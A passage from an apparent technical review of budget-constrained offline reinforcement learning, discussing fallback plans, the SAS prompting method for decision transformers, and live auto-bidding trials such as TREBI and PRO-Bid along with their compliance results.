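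The agent can also follow the rest of its previous plan, which needs no computation. Suppose 6 units of budget remain and the agent adopts a plan whose four steps have predicted costs of 1, 2, 0 and 1. If the first step costs 1 as predicted, 5 units remain and the last three steps need only 3. The agent can therefore continue with the old plan even if the sampler finds nothing new. This works as long as events match the predictions and the plan hasn't run out. After an unexpected cost or a budget cut, the program has to check the remaining steps again.

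If the old plan no longer fits the budget either, the agent can take the new plan with the lowest predicted cost or switch to a separate policy trained only to minimise cost. The separate policy seems safer when there is time to train it in advance, because a planner trained on high-return data may produce few low-cost plans, and the separate policy doesn't depend on sampling one.

A delivery robot on a pavement can stop as a last resort, but stopping may be dangerous for a drone in the air or a ship in a narrow channel. In the advertising trial described below, stopping early would guarantee a violation, because an advertiser who stops bidding can't reach the required sales. The fallback therefore has to suit the application, and the designer should test it from states where the budget is nearly gone.

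If a network takes the remaining budget as an input but was never trained on negative values, the program should replace a negative budget with zero before passing it to the network, while keeping the true value in its own records. The network then at least receives an input that signals low-cost behaviour and that it may have seen in training.

### Safer behaviour without retraining

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) presents SAS, a method intended to make a trained sequence model safer at deployment without changing its weights. Before the run begins, SAS generates a short example of suitable behaviour and gives it to the model, much as a user might put an example in a language model's prompt.

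The model needs a component that predicts future states, so that it can imagine whole runs. For every state and action in an imagined run, SAS calculates an "energy", which is high when the model considers that state and action improbable. It then proceeds in two stages:

1. Imagine N runs from the starting state and choose the one whose highest energy is lowest. Use the few steps leading up to its highest-energy point as a first prompt.
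2. Imagine M more runs from that prompt. Choose the one that most often satisfies a Lyapunov condition, meaning that a measure of danger doesn't rise from one step to the next. Use a few of its steps as the final prompt.

Han and colleagues applied SAS to CDT, the decision transformer with a cost input, on 12 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Average normalised cost fell from 1.18 to 0.895, and the return hardly changed. CDT alone stayed within the cost limit on three tasks and CDT with SAS on nine, although four of those had normalised costs between 0.94 and 0.98. The cost rose on three tasks.

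The results on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks were less favourable. The conference poster by Han and colleagues shows that CDT's cost fell from 1.04 to 0.37, but its return halved, from 0.68 to 0.34. Simply imitating the safe runs gave a return of 0.52 at a cost of 0.82.

The choice of prompt also seems to matter less than the theory suggests. For a decision transformer without a cost input, the average cost on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks was 1.24 without a prompt, 1.13 with a randomly chosen self-generated prompt and 1.03 with SAS. More than half of the improvement came from using any self-generated prompt.

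SAS steers the model towards behaviour that is common in the records rather than enforcing a budget, so it is safe only if the recorded agents were mostly safe. Han and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and attribute SAS's success without cost information to expert demonstrations that concentrate in safe regions. Their theorem bounds the probability of leaving a region of familiar behaviour, not the probability of exceeding a budget. If high-cost runs were the most common in the records, SAS could make the policy less safe.

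The algorithm builds its prompt from the starting state, so a later change of budget would have no effect unless the algorithm ran again. Simulating the runs also takes time, though five per stage worked about as well as 100.

### The advertising trial

Lin and colleagues also tested TREBI for ten days on a live advertising platform, where advertisers bid to show ads to people browsing a site. Each day, an advertiser sets a spending limit and a target return on investment, which is the value of sales per unit of money spent. The policy then bids on the advertiser's behalf.

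For each slot, the platform predicts the probability of a click, the probability that a click leads to a purchase, and the value of the purchase. The policy chooses a weight k between 0.5 and 1.5, and the bid is

k × (click probability × purchase probability × purchase value) / target return.

Suppose the predictions are 2 per cent, 5 per cent and 100. The expected sales are their product, 0.10, and with a target return of 4, the bid at k = 1 is 0.025. If the predictions are right and the advertiser pays the full bid, the return equals the target. A higher k wins more slots but brings in less per unit paid.

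The policy's reward is the advertiser's payment, so it maximises the platform's income, and the constraint protects the advertiser. The method needs an upper limit on cost, but the advertiser has set a lower limit on sales. Lin and colleagues therefore reverse the signs:

total sales / maximum payment > target, or equivalently

−(total sales) < −(target × maximum payment).

With a maximum payment of 100 and a target of 4, the budget is −400. A sale worth 50 has a cost of −50, so it raises the remaining budget from −400 to −350. The advertiser meets the target when the remaining budget reaches zero.

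This formula divides sales by the maximum payment, not the actual payment. An advertiser who pays only 50 and sells 300 has an actual return of 6, above the target of 4, but still violates the formal constraint because sales are below 400. If the trial counted violations this way, some of them came from advertisers who got a good return but spent less than the maximum.

The training data contained 1.94 billion bidding records from 42,376 advertisers over one month. BCORLE(λ), which takes a Lagrange multiplier as input, had bid for 60 per cent of the advertisers, and two other methods had bid for 20 per cent each. The trial covered about 486 million records from 29,660 advertisers. Each advertiser switched among the competing policies so that differences between advertisers would affect the results less.

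| Method | Total payment compared with BCQ-Lagrangian | Runs violating the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| TREBI | +7.15% | 14.69% |
| BCORLE(λ) | +1.55% | 18.66% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0 | 22.94% |
| CPQ | −0.76% | 20.75% |
| BCQ-Sauté | −2.55% | 21.49% |

TREBI had the highest payments and the fewest violations, so it didn't earn more simply by taking more risk. The trial was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap, although the paper reports no confidence intervals.

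The 7.15 per cent gain is relative to a weak baseline. Lin and colleagues trained BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ only once each, for the average budget, so these two results reflect the effect of ignoring the budget more than the quality of either algorithm. BCORLE(λ) is a fairer comparison because it adapts to the budget. TREBI's payments were about 5.5 per cent higher than BCORLE(λ)'s, and its violation rate was about a fifth lower.

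BCORLE(λ) also produced most of the data, which makes that comparison harder to interpret, because TREBI stays close to recorded behaviour and BCORLE(λ) was already built to respect such constraints. The trial can't show how TREBI would do with records from careless bidders. The paper also doesn't give the payments or violation rate of the recorded policies, so it is unclear whether TREBI improved on the mix of policies the platform had been using.

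The violation rate doesn't measure how large the shortfalls were. The policies may also have competed in the same auctions, so some of TREBI's extra payments could have come from slots that another policy would have won. Because the targets changed only once a day, the trial tested how well the policies handled different budgets, but not how well they handled budget changes during a run.

Lin and colleagues don't explain how the platform got its plans in time. The trial averaged more than 560 records per second. At the 1.1 decisions per second that Chen and colleagues measured, planning separately for each record would take about 510 graphics cards, unless each card planned for many bids at once.

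### Later field tests

Later bidding systems reduce this problem by having the slow model set a bid coefficient for a whole period. The platform multiplies each slot's estimated value by the current coefficient, which takes almost no time. *Expert-Guided Diffusion Planner for Auto-Bidding* (2025) uses a diffusion planner this way, with the remaining budget among its inputs. In a week-long test in February 2025, it increased conversions by 11.29 per cent and revenue by 12.36 per cent over DiffBid, an earlier diffusion planner. Skipping some denoising steps reduced computing by a quarter and largely preserved the results. This is evidence that faster sampling can work under a spending budget, but the published results don't include a violation rate.

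*PRO-Bid* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a decision transformer that tracks both the money left and the conversions still needed. With a budget of 100 and a target of at most 5 per conversion, it starts out needing 20 conversions. If it spends 40 on the first six, it has 60 left for the other 14, or about 4.29 each, so it has to bid more carefully. Tracking both quantities avoids TREBI's negative budget and keeps the spending limit separate from the efficiency target.

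On AuctionNet, a public simulation of competing bidders, PRO-Bid exceeded its cost target in 22.9 per cent of runs, compared with 39.6 per cent for CDT. PRO-Bid's violations occurred even though its average cost per conversion was 14 per cent below the target. Removing the token for remaining money raised its violation rate to 29 per cent.

Wu and colleagues then ran a randomised seven-day test on 10 per cent of a large e-commerce platform's traffic. They report that their policy satisfied the constraints better and produced more value than the platform's existing reinforcement learning system. Because sales data are sparse and arrive late, the live version uses expected sales for its remaining-value target. Errors in those forecasts can therefore lead to poor decisions even when the policy's record of spending is exact.

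Other field tests measure compliance differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) includes an eight-day test with 6,000 advertisers and treats a change in total cost of up to 2 per cent as acceptable. *HOBA* (2026) reports the share of the budget spent. In a test of 4,982 campaigns in December 2025, this share rose from 94.2 to 97.8 per cent, and return on investment rose from 2.15 to 2.22. Spending more of the budget is usually what advertisers want, whereas nothing is lost when a policy causes fewer collisions than its limit allows. HOBA also learns from its own interactions with the market, so its results are not evidence for offline learning.

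A simpler design may be easier to run and audit. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) trains a model to predict the total cost and value of each bid multiplier over the rest of the period. A small calculation then finds a multiplier that meets both the budget and the efficiency target. For example, if the predicted costs are 70 at a multiplier of 0.8 and 100 at 1.0, cutting the remaining budget from 100 to 70 immediately lowers the multiplier from 1.0 to 0.8. An engineer can trace a violation to a specific prediction error. On AuctionNet, the method beat the strongest competitor by 7.8 per cent.

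These field tests risked money, but not people or machines. Chen and colleagues leave real-world validation of SDGD to future work, and the robot arm test by Sayar and colleagues used safety rules for each state instead of a budget.
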